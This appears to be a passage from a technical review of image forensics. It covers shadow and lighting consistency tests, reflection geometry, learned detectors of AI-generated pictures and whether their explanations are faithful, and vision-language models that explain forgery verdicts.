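The dark side of an object, called an attached shadow, can also help locate the light. The analyst marks a short line where the lit side turns dark, and the light must lie on the bright side of that line. Each line gives one inequality, which rules out only half of the image plane, but any fold in a shirt can supply such a line.

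### The smallest conflict as the explanation

When the test fails, the program searches for a small group of shadows that cannot share a light. It starts with two random shadows, adds others one at a time until no light position fits them all, repeats this from different starting pairs, and keeps the smallest group it finds. In one composite, Kee and colleagues entered 31 constraints (wedges and half-planes). The program reduced these to three, which came from the shadow of an angel's wing on a cloth, a shadow that the cloth cast on itself, and the shadow of the angel's chin on her neck.

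The invented picture also needs three shadows to show that it is false. The posts' lines meet at (0, 10). The figure's line meets the left post's line at (8, 26), another possible position for a light. It meets the right post's line at (8, −10), below both shadows, where a light behind the camera could be. An analyst could therefore write that a single light could have produced any two of these shadows, but not all three.

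This finding doesn't show which of the three objects was inserted, since removing any one of them ends the conflict. Other shadows can settle that. If ten more in the scene lead to (0, 10), the figure is the object that doesn't match the rest.

An opposing expert can check the finding with a ruler. Kee and colleagues argue that the experts then dispute whether the analyst marked the right range of points, which is much easier to settle than whether the lighting looks right. In this example, the critic would have to argue that the figure's head might be almost 2 units to the left of where it appears.

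### How many shadows the test needs

A single shadow rules out few light positions. Kee and colleagues rendered a scene with 147 different light positions and checked how often a random light would fit the shadows. It fitted one shadow constraint 73 percent of the time, three constraints 25 percent, five 10 percent and twenty 1 percent.

They then simulated about a million composites in which some objects had light from a different direction. The more constraints they used, the smaller the difference in lighting they could detect:

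| Constraints | Lighting difference at which the test caught 80% of composites |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100° |
| 20 | 35° |
| 50 | 10° |

Kee and colleagues say it is fairly easy to find 50 constraints in a typical photograph. A photograph of four captives in a dim room may offer far fewer.

Every genuine scene in the simulation passed, but a program drew the constraints from the rendered scenes, so the result doesn't account for analysts' mistakes. In an informal trial, five people with some photo-editing experience had an hour of training and then took about 30 minutes each to expose a composite. All five succeeded, though one drew an invalid constraint and had to correct it. If an analyst gets one wedge in a hundred wrong, a set of 50 has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one bad wedge, which can be enough to create a false conflict. It is therefore sensible to draw wider wedges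 for the smallest conflicting group and run the test again.

The method assumes a single dominant light, such as the sun or a flash. Two lamps usually give each object two shadows, so the analyst can see that the assumption is wrong. A large window or an overcast sky produces soft shadows without clear edges, so the analyst may have to draw wedges too wide to exclude anything. Lens distortion bends straight lines, but the analyst can correct it with standard software or widen the wedges to allow for it.

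### Light direction from an object's outline

Two people photographed from the waist up may have no usable cast shadows, but the shading on their bodies also depends on the light. A matte surface is brightest where it faces the light and gets darker as it turns away. For the lit part of the surface,

brightness = A + Xx + Yy + Zz,

where (x, y, z) is the direction in which the surface faces (right, up and towards the camera), (X, Y, Z) is the direction of the light multiplied by its strength, and A is the even background light.

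A single picture doesn't normally show which way each part of a surface faces, except at the outline. There the surface is just turning out of sight, so the direction it faces has no component toward the camera (z = 0) and points straight out from the outline. Nillius and Eklundh, in *Automatic Estimation of the Projected Light Source Direction*, used this fact to estimate a light's direction automatically. Johnson and Farid (2005), in *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting inconsistencies in lighting*, applied this kind of estimate to suspected composites of people.

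Suppose a head has a brightness of 100 at its rightmost point, 120 at the top, and 139 halfway between them, where the surface faces equally right and up. The three equations are X + A = 100, Y + A = 120 and 0.707X + 0.707Y + A = 139. Solving them gives A = 40, X = 60 and Y = 80, so the light comes from the right, 53° above the horizontal. In practice, the analyst would find the best fit to many points. If the light on a person standing beside this one appears to come from the upper left, the two may come from different photographs. In Scientific American, Farid describes using lighting inconsistencies to examine a picture that people suspected of combining two subjects.

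Because z is 0 everywhere on the outline, Z drops out of the equations. The method therefore can't tell a light in front of a person from one behind, and would miss a composite whose lighting differed only in that way. It also requires a matte surface of one colour and a fairly small, distant light, as Diatrope's *Jan Vermeer, Girl with a pearl earring* explains in applying the method to a painting.

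### Nine numbers for complicated lighting

Most scenes have light from several directions, including the sky and nearby walls. Johnson and Farid (2007) extended the method to such scenes by describing the whole lighting environment with a few numbers. This is possible because each patch of a matte surface collects light from every direction it faces, which averages out the detail in the surroundings. Brightness therefore changes smoothly as the surface turns, and a sum of nine simple patterns can describe it:

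brightness = a + bx + cy + dz + e·xy + f·xz + g·yz + h(x² − y²) + k(3z² − 1).

The constant a is the average light, b, c and d describe light that is stronger on one side than the other, and the other five describe finer variation. *Shedding Light* (Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues, 2026) reports that these nine patterns account for more than 99 percent of the energy of the light falling on a matte surface.

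On an outline, z is 0, so the terms with d, f and g vanish and the last term becomes part of the constant, leaving only five numbers. To estimate all nine, the analyst needs the object's three-dimensional shape. This is now practical for faces because software can fit a three-dimensional model to a single photograph, as Farid notes in *Photo forensics from lighting environments*. The analyst estimates the nine numbers for each of two people and checks whether the two sets agree.

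Differences in material can look like differences in light. A white shirt above dark trousers, for example, would suggest a strong light from above. The 2007 method therefore required a user to select outlines of a single material. FAU's *Handling Multiple Materials for Exposure of Digital Forgeries using 2-D Lighting Environments* relaxes this requirement by adding a correction for each material. A more basic problem is that a photograph shows only half of an object. Giroux and colleagues explain that the nine patterns overlap on the visible half, so the estimated numbers depend partly on the method used. An analyst should use the same method on both people and avoid comparing the results with values published elsewhere.

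Farid found that the lighting on faces from diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step, often differed from that on real faces. The lighting on faces from GANs was nearly indistinguishable from real lighting. When a diffusion model placed two people or objects side by side, the lighting on one often didn't match the lighting on the other. A forger can't easily fix this, because the pattern of light depends on three-dimensional shape and most editing is done in two dimensions. But fitting models to a picture takes time and sometimes manual work, so the method doesn't suit large numbers of pictures. *Exposing Photo Manipulation From Shading and Shadows*, by Kee, O'Brien and Farid, combines the two kinds of evidence.

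### Reflections in a mirror

Reflections in flat mirrors follow a similar rule, which O'Brien and Farid use in *Exposing Photo Manipulation With Inconsistent Reflections*. A straight line from any point to its reflection is perpendicular to the mirror, so all such lines are parallel in the scene. When the camera views the mirror at an angle, these lines converge on one point in the picture.

Suppose that a lamp at (2, 3) has its reflection at (6, 4), and a vase at (2, 1) has its reflection at (6, 3). The lines joining these objects to their reflections meet at (10, 5) when extended. If a chair at (2, −1) has its reflection at (6, 1.5), its line passes through (10, 4), 1 unit below the meeting point. The chair's reflection should have been at a height of 2.

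The difference of half a unit would be hard to notice by eye. But a mistake in marking the points could also produce it, so the analyst should mark as many pairs as possible, using corners and tips. The analyst should also test each mirror separately, because the meeting point depends on which way the mirror faces. The rule doesn't apply to curved mirrors.

### Classifiers that saw only geometry

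Drawing lines by hand is too slow for thousands of pictures. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) trained three classifiers without giving them the pixels. One received only the straight lines that a program found in the picture. Another received a map of estimated perspective, which records how each part of the picture relates to the horizon and to the vertical. The third received only the outlines of objects and their shadows. Kandinsky 3, a diffusion model, generated the fake training pictures from the captions of the real photographs.

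To check that any success came from geometry, Sarkar and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels, then focused on pictures it classified poorly. On pictures where it did no better than chance (an AUC of about 0.5), the best geometric classifier reached 0.82 for indoor scenes and 0.84 for outdoor ones. On pictures it had misclassified, the geometric classifiers reached up to 0.82. Across all the tests on pictures generated by Kandinsky, the AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.97.

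The classifiers also worked on pictures from DALL·E 3, Firefly, PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion XL, but not on those from DeepFloyd. A classifier trained on DeepFloyd's pictures could detect them but worked poorly on pictures from other generators. This suggests that different generators can leave different kinds of geometric irregularity.

The line and perspective classifiers mostly detected the same pictures, while the shadow classifier's detections overlapped less with theirs. On difficult indoor pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, the line and perspective classifiers each detected about 87 percent and the shadow classifier about 65 percent. Only 2 percent were missed by all three. These figures cover only generated pictures, so they don't show how often the classifiers would wrongly flag a real photograph.

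The results are good evidence that the geometry of those generators' pictures differed from that of photographs, but weaker evidence that each detected picture broke a rule of perspective. A generator that placed furniture or horizons in unusual positions would also produce unusual sets of lines, even if every line was correct. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistics of the lines, perspective and shadows could detect generated pictures better than chance, although the trained classifiers did better. The classifiers produce a score and a heatmap, which an analyst can't check with a ruler. However, a heatmap over two chairs might prompt someone to draw the wedges, which would provide an explanation that the classifier's output lacks.

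### How well current generators obey the light

Those generators are now old. Newer tests have mostly used editing tools, which have to match the light in a real photograph.

Giroux and colleagues asked 16 models to insert a matte grey sphere into photographs of indoor scenes. The original photographs contained a real sphere in the same place, which the researchers had covered with a flat grey disc. They then fitted a computer-rendered sphere to each result to find the direction of its light, and compared this with the direction in the original. Some of the median errors were:

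| Model | Median error in light direction |
|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Fill | 11.4° |
| Z-Image Turbo | 11.9° |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | 15.7° |
| HiDream | 24.8° |
| Hunyuan 2.1 | 28.2° |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 34.8° |

Newer models weren't more accurate, and the most accurate, FLUX.1 Fill, dates from November 2024. The fitting procedure can be off by up to about 9° on real spheres, so the best models' actual errors may be smaller than the measured ones. Errors were largest when the light came from above and behind the scene, with a median of about 42° even after leaving out the three worst models, compared with about 12° for light from the front.

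For most models, these errors are smaller than the 30° to 40° or so that people tend to notice in real scenes. The shadow test would often miss them too. In the simulations by Kee and colleagues, detecting a difference of 35° took 20 constraints and detecting 10° took 50. The comparison is rough, because Kee and colleagues measured angles in the picture and Giroux and colleagues measured them in three dimensions. Still, detecting an error of 16° would probably take several dozen usable shadows. The tests also covered only indoor scenes with one main light.

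For *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026) took about 1,000 pairs of indoor photographs, each pair showing the same view with a lamp on and with it off. They gave six models one picture from each pair and asked for the other. They mapped the lamp's effect by dividing each pixel's brightness in one picture by its brightness in the other, then compared the map for the generated picture with the real one, after adjusting for overall exposure and colour. Nano Banana Pro had the lowest error, scoring 0.81 for switching the lamp on, and GPT Image 1.5 had the highest, at 2.34. A score of 1 means that the two maps differ on average by about as much as a typical point in a map differs from that map's median. The scores leave out each model's worst fifth of pictures, so they somewhat understate the errors.

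Küchler and colleagues describe the best models as remarkably consistent with real physics. But errors were larger in areas that received little light from the lamp, and the models differed most from one another in mirrors. When Flux 2 Max switched the lamp off, it left behind the shadows that the lamp had cast from a staircase. An analyst examining an edited picture might therefore start with reflections and with shadows that no visible light could have cast.

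Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did the Light Come From?*, removed an object's shadow from real photographs and had the editor FLUX.1 Kontext draw a new one. The instruction didn't include a direction. Three annotators judged that the new shadow fell the right way in 85.9 percent of scenes. When the picture already had a shadow pointing the wrong way, the editor corrected it in 83.2 percent. Roughly one shadow in seven was still wrong, and a plainly wrong direction needs only a few other shadows to expose it. (The vision-language models in the same study were mostly close to guessing when they had to pick the correct shadow.)

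A generator that invents a whole scene has no real lighting to copy, and may do worse. *ControlVP* (2025) reports that text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion often draw parallel lines that fail to meet at a common vanishing point, especially on buildings. In July 2025, according to PetaPixel, Farid held the same view of AI-generated pictures in general.

Farid had earlier suggested that generators might eventually learn consistent perspective. Kupferschmidt (2026), in *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back*, reports that better fakes increasingly challenge these methods, but Farid still relies on them. "Shadows are amazing. Lighting is amazing. Geometry is amazing," he says in an excerpt published by Longreads (2026).

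### Why consistent shadows prove little

A picture passes the test if a single light could have produced the shadows the analyst marked, so a forgery can pass too. Kee and colleagues moved a toy robot's shadow in Photoshop, but only along the rays from the light, so every line still led to the light and the picture passed. In another composite, they rotated an apple and left its shadow unchanged. The apple passed because its wedge was wide enough to include the light's true position.

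Such care once took skill, but software can now do much of it. *MultiShadow* (2026) presents a program that draws shadows for several inserted objects at once and fits them to the scene. Ordinary computer graphics software calculates shadows and reflections from a three-dimensional model of the scene, so a picture of an event that never happened can also satisfy every rule in this section exactly.

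## Do learned detectors decide by the cues that explanations name?

An analyst may find spectral peaks in a picture that a learned detector has also flagged, but the detector may have flagged it for some other reason. A report that attributes the detector's score to the peaks would then be wrong, even though the picture is fake and the peaks are there. With most learned detectors, nobody knows in advance which cue determines the score, so researchers must find out by experiment.

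### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers usually test an explanation by removing or altering the cue it names, keeping the rest of the picture as it was, and running the detector again. Suppose a detector scores a picture at 0.96 and someone attributes the score to peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum. If removing the peaks lowers the score to 0.10, the explanation passes the test. If the score falls only to 0.95, it didn't depend on the peaks.

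Zhang and colleagues distinguish an artefact, a trace that may indicate manipulation, from evidence, an artefact that demonstrably supports the detector's prediction. A detector can have an informative artefact among its inputs and hardly use it. Kuturin and colleagues gave their detector 44 hand-designed measurements of the spectrum and the noise residual alongside the features of a large vision model. The measurements alone separated real from synthetic pictures fairly well, scoring 0.71 on a scale where guessing gives 0.25. But adding them to the vision model's features improved the result by only 0.0009, though the gain was about 0.036 on files in their original formats. An explanation of this detector's verdicts that cited the spectrum would therefore usually describe a real property of the picture that had almost no effect on the verdict.

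A detector may still use a cue even if removing the cue leaves the score unchanged. Suppose a detector flags any picture with either spectral peaks or unnaturally smooth texture, and a picture has both. The verdict changes only if someone both erases the peaks and roughens the texture. It therefore helps to also add the cue to a genuine photograph. The explanation is much more secure if the detector stops flagging a fake when the cue is removed and starts flagging a real photograph when the cue is added.

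### What heatmaps leave out

A heatmap marks a place in the picture without identifying the signal there, as with the soldier's hands in the hostage photograph. The problem is worse for a detector that also works on the spectrum, because each point in a spectrum combines contributions from the whole picture and doesn't correspond to any one place in it. *An Explainable FFT-Based Spatial-Frequency Fusion Framework for Deepfake Detection* (Kirui, Hyuk and colleagues, 2026) presents such a detector and explains it with maps that highlight the eyes, mouth, nose and edges of the face. The maps don't show whether the detector responded to a frequency pattern or to a badly drawn lip.

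Many studies check a heatmap by measuring how well it overlaps with the forged area. In *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025), for example, at least one of two maps overlapped meaningfully with the forged area in 82 percent of the fakes that the system caught. But a map can outline the forged area perfectly while the detector is responding to the background. *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors* (Baldassarre, Debard and colleagues, 2022) also scores maps on smoothness, compactness and sparsity, which it presents as measures of how useful a map is to people, separate from faithfulness.

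In *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024) tested whether five explanation methods identified the image segments a detector relied on. They took fake faces that the detector had caught and added slight noise to the segments each method ranked highest, adjusting it step by step to push the verdict towards "real". This attack should succeed more often when a method has identified the right segments. On one type of face swap, attacking the top three segments from LIME, which hides random combinations of segments and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores, reduced the detector's accuracy from 97.8 to 24.5 percent. With segments from Grad-CAM++, which works from the detector's internal gradients, accuracy was still 57.1 percent. These figures compare the methods with one another, but not with segments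 chosen at random.

Kuturin and colleagues did include a random map, along with one that always marks the centre of the picture. They blurred the regions that each map ranked highest, measured how far the detector's score fell, and subtracted the fall that the random map produced. They ran 17 maps on 200 locally edited photographs and 60 fully generated ones. Twelve maps did measurably better than random on the edited photographs and eight on the generated ones. No variant of Grad-CAM did so on either. Some of the results for edited photographs were:

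| Map | Extra fall in score compared with a random map | Overlap with the edited area |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (hides each part in turn) | 0.176 | 0.256 |
| Kuturin and colleagues' own map | 0.155 | 0.466 |
| Blob at the centre, ignoring the detector | 0.037 (within chance) | 0.462 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 (within chance) | 0.183 |
| Random map | 0 | 0.170 |

The centre blob uses no information about the detector, yet its overlap with the edited region is almost the highest because edits tend to be near the middle of the image. Occlusion is much better at identifying what changes the detector's score, but it overlaps far less with the edit. Overlap is therefore a poor substitute for a faithfulness test.

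The results also depended on the detector. An earlier version of Kuturin and colleagues' detector called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and for that version no map beat the random one. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, found that the maps for a single detector were also less reliable where it performed worse. Biswas divided each picture into 64 patches, removed them one at a time, and checked whether the patches that Grad-CAM marked as important were the ones that changed the score most. Across 20 generators, this agreement had a correlation of 0.94 with the detector's AUC. The marked patches tended to matter for a face-swapping program on which the AUC was 0.95, but Grad-CAM's markings had no relation to the patches' effects for the image generator PixArt, on which the AUC was 0.43. The maps are therefore least reliable on unfamiliar generators, where an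 analyst most needs help.

Biswas's more favourable result for Grad-CAM comes from a convolutional network trained on face swaps, while Kuturin and colleagues used a vision transformer on product photographs. A method that works on one architecture may not work on another. Results also depend on how regions are removed. When Kuturin and colleagues replaced regions with an average colour instead of blurring them, the advantage of a whole family of maps became a disadvantage. They offer their own map as a way to locate edits and don't call it an explanation.

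### Erasing the spectral peaks

Some experiments test a specific signal instead of an image region. Many researchers had assumed that learned detectors use the regular peaks that decoders leave in the spectrum. Mandelli and colleagues tested this by erasing the peaks. They set each generated picture's spectrum to zero at the points of an 8 by 8 grid, except at zero frequency, and converted it back into a picture. Erasing single points left some of the peaks' energy behind, so they erased a small disc around each point instead. They repeated this with a 16 by 16 grid.

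They used the 1,000 uncompressed pictures from each of eight generators on which they had tested their peak-only detectors, and seven published learned detectors. Two of these found too few of the original pictures to be informative. The table gives the average change in the number of detections for the other five, leaving out generators on which a detector had started below 70 percent, and for the peak-only detectors on all eight generators:

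| Detector | 8 by 8 grid erased | 16 by 16 grid erased |
|---|---|---|
| Peak-only, 8 by 8 | −83% | −83% |
| Peak-only, 16 by 16 | −69% | −97% |
| Corvi's 2023 detector | −45% | −51% |
| B-Free | −11% | −26% |
| DE-FAKE | −2% | −9% |
| Mandelli's 2024 detector | −1% | −6% |
| Koutlis and Papadopoulos's detector | +2% | 0% |

The peak-only detectors collapsed, which confirms that the procedure removes the peaks. Corvi's detector lost about half its detections, while results for three of the learned detectors barely changed. Mandelli and colleagues suggest that many detectors learn to favour other cues because developers train them on compressed pictures, in which the JPEG grid covers the peaks.

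The losses behind these averages varied widely between generators. Erasing the smaller grid made Corvi's detector lose 98 percent of its detections on pictures from Flux.1 and none on those from Leonardo AI. Erasing the larger grid made B-Free lose 83 percent on Flux.1, although its average loss was moderate. An explanation concerns one picture, so for these two detectors an analyst would have to repeat the erasure on that picture to find out whether the peaks affected the decision.

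The erasure itself may have changed the scores, because neither cameras nor generators leave neat holes in a spectrum, so the altered picture is unlike anything in the detectors' training. A second experiment gives some sign of this. When Mandelli and colleagues erased peaks from laundered photographs, B-Free flagged 30 to 43 percent more of them as synthetic, and another detector flagged more than twice as many. Removing a sign of synthesis shouldn't make a picture look more synthetic, so those detectors probably responded to some side effect of the procedure. Erasing equally many frequencies where there are no peaks could measure such side effects. They are less of a concern for the detectors whose scores held steady despite both the loss of the peaks and the disturbance. For those detectors, the result would be misleading only if the two effects happened to cancel out, or if the peaks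 were one of several cues that could each have produced the verdict.

### Regenerating a photograph in small steps

If detectors mostly don't need the peaks, they must respond to something else. The most robust ones use a foundation model, a large general-purpose network trained on huge collections of pictures. Developers leave the network unchanged and train only a simple classifier on the features it outputs. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) investigated which properties of a picture affect such a detector's score in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*.

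Real and generated pictures normally differ in many ways, including their subject, which makes it hard to tell which cues a detector uses. Cozzolino and colleagues avoided this problem by making synthetic versions of real photographs. They used DDIM, a version of the diffusion process that involves no randomness and so can also run approximately backwards, from a photograph towards noise. They ran it backwards to different depths and then forwards again. At depth 0, the photograph passes only through the autoencoder. At full depth, the model rebuilds it from almost pure noise, and the result often differs visibly from the original. Intermediate depths produce pictures with the same content but more processing by the generator as the depth increases.

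They did this to 1,000 photographs with two versions of Stable Diffusion. The measured similarity to the original hardly changed up to about half depth, but the detector's average score passed 0.5, the threshold for "synthetic", at shallow depths. The people, objects and layout were the same, so the detector couldn't have been responding to a misshapen hand or an implausible scene.

To find which part of the spectrum mattered, they took pictures regenerated to 40 percent depth that the detector had flagged, and swapped frequency bands between each picture and its original. One hybrid combined the coarse structure of the real photograph with the fine detail of the regenerated one, and the other did the reverse. The two sources are nearly identical, so the hybrids look natural, which answers much of the objection about unfamiliar pictures. The verdict mostly matched the picture that supplied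 the coarse structure. Restoring only the original's lowest frequencies, from 0 to 0.05, was enough to change the verdict from fake to real. If that figure is in cycles per pixel, these frequencies correspond to patterns that repeat every 20 pixels or more, far broader than the patterns behind any decoder peak. Three detectors, built on two foundation models, behaved this way.

The experiment is weaker evidence about high frequencies because the detectors shrink every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. A 512-pixel photograph shrunk to that size keeps only frequencies below about 0.22 cycles per pixel, so any finer traces the generator left couldn't have influenced the score. This may be why swapping more of the spectrum made no further difference beyond a cut-off of about 0.25. The finding about the very lowest frequencies doesn't depend on the shrinking.

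Detectors of this kind work well on generators they weren't trained on. Cozzolino and colleagues trained the classifier only on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and genuine photographs, then tested it on ten generators. With the largest version of DINOv3, a foundation model trained on images without text, the AUC averaged 0.988 and was lowest for Adobe's Firefly, at 0.922. With OpenCLIP, an older model, it averaged 0.849. Accuracy stayed fairly stable after resizing and JPEG compression down to quality 55, and the detector missed noticeably more fakes only after strong blurring or added noise. Passing genuine photographs through an autoencoder raised the false positive rate from 2.1 to 4.5 percent, far below the 91 percent that Nebioglu and colleagues measured for Corvi's detector.

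What the low-frequency difference consists of is still unclear. Cozzolino and colleagues found that the regenerated pictures vary less than real ones. They measured this in the generator's compressed code by the effective dimensionality,

ED = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the share of the total variance that lies in direction j. If two directions each hold half the variance, ED is 2. If one holds 90 percent, it falls to 1.4. ED fell as the depth increased up to about three quarters, so the regenerated pictures concentrate their variation in fewer directions. But this is a property of a collection of pictures, and nobody has shown that changing it changes the detector's verdict.

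Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3*, reached a related result by damaging the pictures. Blanking out half the patches lowered DINOv3's accuracy by only 0.1 points on average, while shuffling patches among their neighbours lowered it by 5.6. Completely shuffling a smoothed picture brought accuracy close to guessing. They conclude that the cue lies in the picture's global structure, and suggest inconsistent perspective, illumination and layout as examples. That suggestion fits poorly with the regenerated photographs, which kept the layout of real scenes and were still flagged.

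These models may also do well because they saw generated pictures during training. AI-generated pictures have spread across the web since 2023, so Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that newer foundation models have probably absorbed many of them. In their tests, newer models did far better than their predecessors, which fits this explanation. Cozzolino and colleagues reply that their detector also recognised pictures from PixelDiT and Scale-RAE, which came out too late to be in the training data. The models therefore can't have memorised those two generators' pictures, but they could still have learned from older pictures what generated ones have in common. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a conclusive test would require training foundation models with and without synthetic pictures.

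### Putting the original pixels back around an edit

A local AI edit is an unusually clean test because researchers know exactly which pixels the tool was supposed to change. Nebioglu and colleagues made 30,000 such edits with three tools that pass the whole picture through an autoencoder, then copied the original photograph's pixels back everywhere outside the edited area. This left the generated content unchanged, so a detector that had recognised that content should still have flagged the picture.

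Most of the detectors did not decide by the cues that explanations name. After the restoration, accuracy on a balanced mix of real and edited pictures, where guessing gives 50 percent, fell from 94 to 55 percent for Corvi's detector, from 91 to 55 percent for the commercial detector Hive, and from 93 to 56 percent for Sightengine. Hive caught 83 percent of the ordinary edits but only 10 percent after the restoration. B-Free held up best, at 81 percent overall, but it managed only 56 percent on pictures where the edit covered a fifth of the frame or less, which were about three quarters of the collection.

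The restored picture is a mixture of camera pixels and decoder pixels, with a seam between them, so it might have confused the detectors simply by being strange. Nebioglu and colleagues checked this by varying the ingredients separately. Corvi's detector flagged the following shares of pictures:

| Version of the picture | Flagged as fake |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder, with no edit | 91% |
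| Ordinary AI edit | 89% |
| Same edit, original pixels put back inside the edited area | 88% |
| Same edit, original pixels put back outside the edited area | 11% |
| Edit by a tool that works directly on pixels | 10% |

The fourth version is also a mixture with a seam, and the detector still flagged it, even though it no longer contained any generated content. The last version has no pasted seam and no autoencoder trace, and the detector mostly missed it. The verdict depended on whether the background had been through the autoencoder. When Nebioglu and colleagues showed the detector only the unedited background, it was as accurate (95 percent) as with the whole picture. Other alterations also did less harm, with Hive staying at 88 percent or better after blurring, JPEG compression or an added spot of light.

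This detector might flag a photograph in which a tool has replaced one face, while the accompanying report attributes the score to unnatural skin in that face. The report would correctly identify the face as false but give the wrong reason for the score, because the detector would probably have flagged the photograph even with the real face in place. An analyst who trusted the explanation would also expect the detector to catch other replaced faces, including those made with a tool that restores the background.

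The experiment is limited by its three editing tools, which are now old. Nebioglu and colleagues couldn't apply the exact procedure to closed commercial editors that redraw the whole picture without revealing which area was meant to change. The restoration also has little effect on detectors that don't respond to the autoencoder's trace, though Zhou and colleagues found that their foundation-model detectors perform poorly on local edits anyway.

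Removing an unwanted cue from the training pictures doesn't necessarily make a detector use the intended one. When Nebioglu and colleagues trained a network on restored pictures, its accuracy on such pictures rose from 57 to 67 percent, still far below the 95 percent it had reached on ordinary edits. Kuturin and colleagues found that their detector was separating WebP files from JPEGs, so they converted the synthetic training pictures to WebP and trained it again. The new detector scored 0.998 on converted pictures but caught only a quarter of the synthetic files in their original format, apparently because it had learned to recognise the conversion. They fixed most of the problem only by converting the genuine pictures in the same way, and even then re-saving in a different format or quality could move a third of the pictures across the decision threshold.

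### Readable detectors and robust ones

Mandelli and colleagues' peak-only detector has an explanation that anyone can recompute, but they expect simple JPEG compression to defeat it. The foundation-model detectors survive compression, but the best available description of their cue is only a band of frequencies in which generated pictures differ from real ones. Because the difference is unspecified, an analyst can't measure it in a disputed picture and compare the result with genuine photographs.

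Zhou and colleagues' tests give an idea of the performance gap. They trained many detectors on the same pictures and tested them on four collections from social media and online communities. DINOv3 with a simple classifier reached 94 percent accuracy, while FreqNet, which uses frequency traces, reached 57 percent and NPR, which uses the marks left by enlarging an image, reached 56 percent. On one collection, NPR correctly accepted 99.9 percent of the real pictures but caught under 5 percent of the fakes. FreqNet and NPR are neural networks and can't be fully interpreted either, so the comparison shows how quickly low-level traces fade outside the laboratory but not how a detector that relies only on measured evidence would have done.

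Several newer designs are meant to combine the two. Zhang and colleagues' detector shrinks the picture, enlarges it again, and measures how much the fine detail changes at three scales. A network combines the result with DINOv3's features to give each patch a score e between 0 and 1, and the classifier averages DINOv3's features over the picture, giving each patch the weight 1 + e. The detector reached 97.7 percent accuracy on generators absent from its training. But the measurement can at most double a patch's weight, and the averaged features still come from DINOv3. It would be accurate to explain that the detector gave a patch extra weight partly because of its fine detail, but not that the fine detail produced the verdict.

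Another approach makes the detector decide from named concepts. *DF-CBM* (2026) describes a detector for faked faces that first estimates how strongly each of a list of manipulation signs is present in a region of the face, then computes its verdict from those estimates. The intervention test is part of this design, since a user can change one estimate and see how that affects the verdict. *Why Fake?* (2026) applies a similar test inside an existing detector, by transplanting the concept values of one picture into the internal representation of another and checking whether the verdict changes accordingly. The concept values are still a network's estimates, so a second analyst can't measure a score such as 0.8 for "blurred jawline" with a ruler or a Fourier transform.

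*FACT* (2026) keeps the physical measurements separate from the learned detectors. It gives an AI agent five learned detectors and a set of simple tools that measure the spectrum, noise residual, JPEG traces and texture, and the agent chooses which to use for each picture. Every measurement can be checked, but the agent could still take its verdict from a learned detector and cite the spectrum as its reason. One could test for this by changing the spectral measurement, keeping the detectors' scores fixed, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

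## Can language models give explanations that rest on measurement?

Most people who need a forensic verdict can't interpret a Fourier spectrum but can follow a written explanation. A vision-language model will write one for any picture, but getting it to base the explanation on measurements is much harder. The first systems learned mainly from examples of what such explanations look like.

### Learning to describe forgeries

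FakeShield, one of the earliest, was trained on existing collections of forged pictures, with descriptions of the tampering that its developers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write. In *SIDA*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) assembled 300,000 real, generated and locally edited pictures and had GPT-4o explain 3,000 of them, with a separate instruction for each type. Five people checked and corrected the explanations.

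SIDA outputs a special marker along with its text, and a small classifier uses the model's internal state at that marker to decide whether the picture is real, generated or edited. A second marker produces the outline of the edited area. The written explanation is separate from the classifier's verdict, so it can include a cue that the classifier never used.

*AIGI-Holmes* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used four open models to explain pictures and score one another's explanations. The best-scoring explanations became a training set for 65,000 pictures. For 20,000 of these, small specialised detectors had first found a common defect, such as garbled writing, a malformed body or wrong perspective, and the instructions pointed the models to it. For the other 45,000, the instructions listed general criteria, including texture and clarity, which the models judged by looking at the pictures.

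The same four models also wrote explanations for the wrong verdict. Zhou and colleagues paired these with the correct ones and trained AIGI-Holmes to prefer the latter. This is a sensible use of bad examples, but it also shows how easily such models can justify either verdict. The team warns that a model trained on explanations may copy their templates without understanding what caused the defect, so it had people correct some of the model's texts. AIGI-Holmes also has an extra encoder that looks for traces of enlargement, and the program merges that encoder's prediction with the language model's. The verdict may therefore depend on a trace that the text doesn't mention.

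### What the image encoder misses

A vision-language model uses an image encoder, a network that converts a picture into features the language model can use. Many of these encoders come from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Captions describe people, objects and scenes but rarely mention noise, so this training does little to make the encoder distinguish two copies of a photograph that differ only in their noise residual. Tan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection*, argue that such encoders cannot detect misaligned JPEG blocks or anomalies in the noise, and that a model without this evidence may make up an explanation.

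"Cannot perceive" is probably too strong, because simple classifiers can recognise generated pictures from the features of foundation models, including one of the CLIP type, as the previous section described. But such a classifier needs only a difference between two groups of pictures. To explain the verdict, the language model would have to put that difference into words, and its training texts don't describe it.

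In *X2-DFD*, Chen, Yan and colleagues tested which cues the vision-language model LLaVA can use to detect faked faces. GPT-4o wrote a yes-or-no question for each cue, and the researchers ranked the cues by how often LLaVA answered correctly for a set of real and fake faces. LLaVA did well on facial structure and skin tone and poorly on lighting and on blending, the marks left where a forger merges one face into another. The researchers therefore added a separate blending detector and put its score, a number between 0 and 1, into the question. LLaVA's answer ends by describing the blending artefacts as "obvious" or "minimal", without giving the score.

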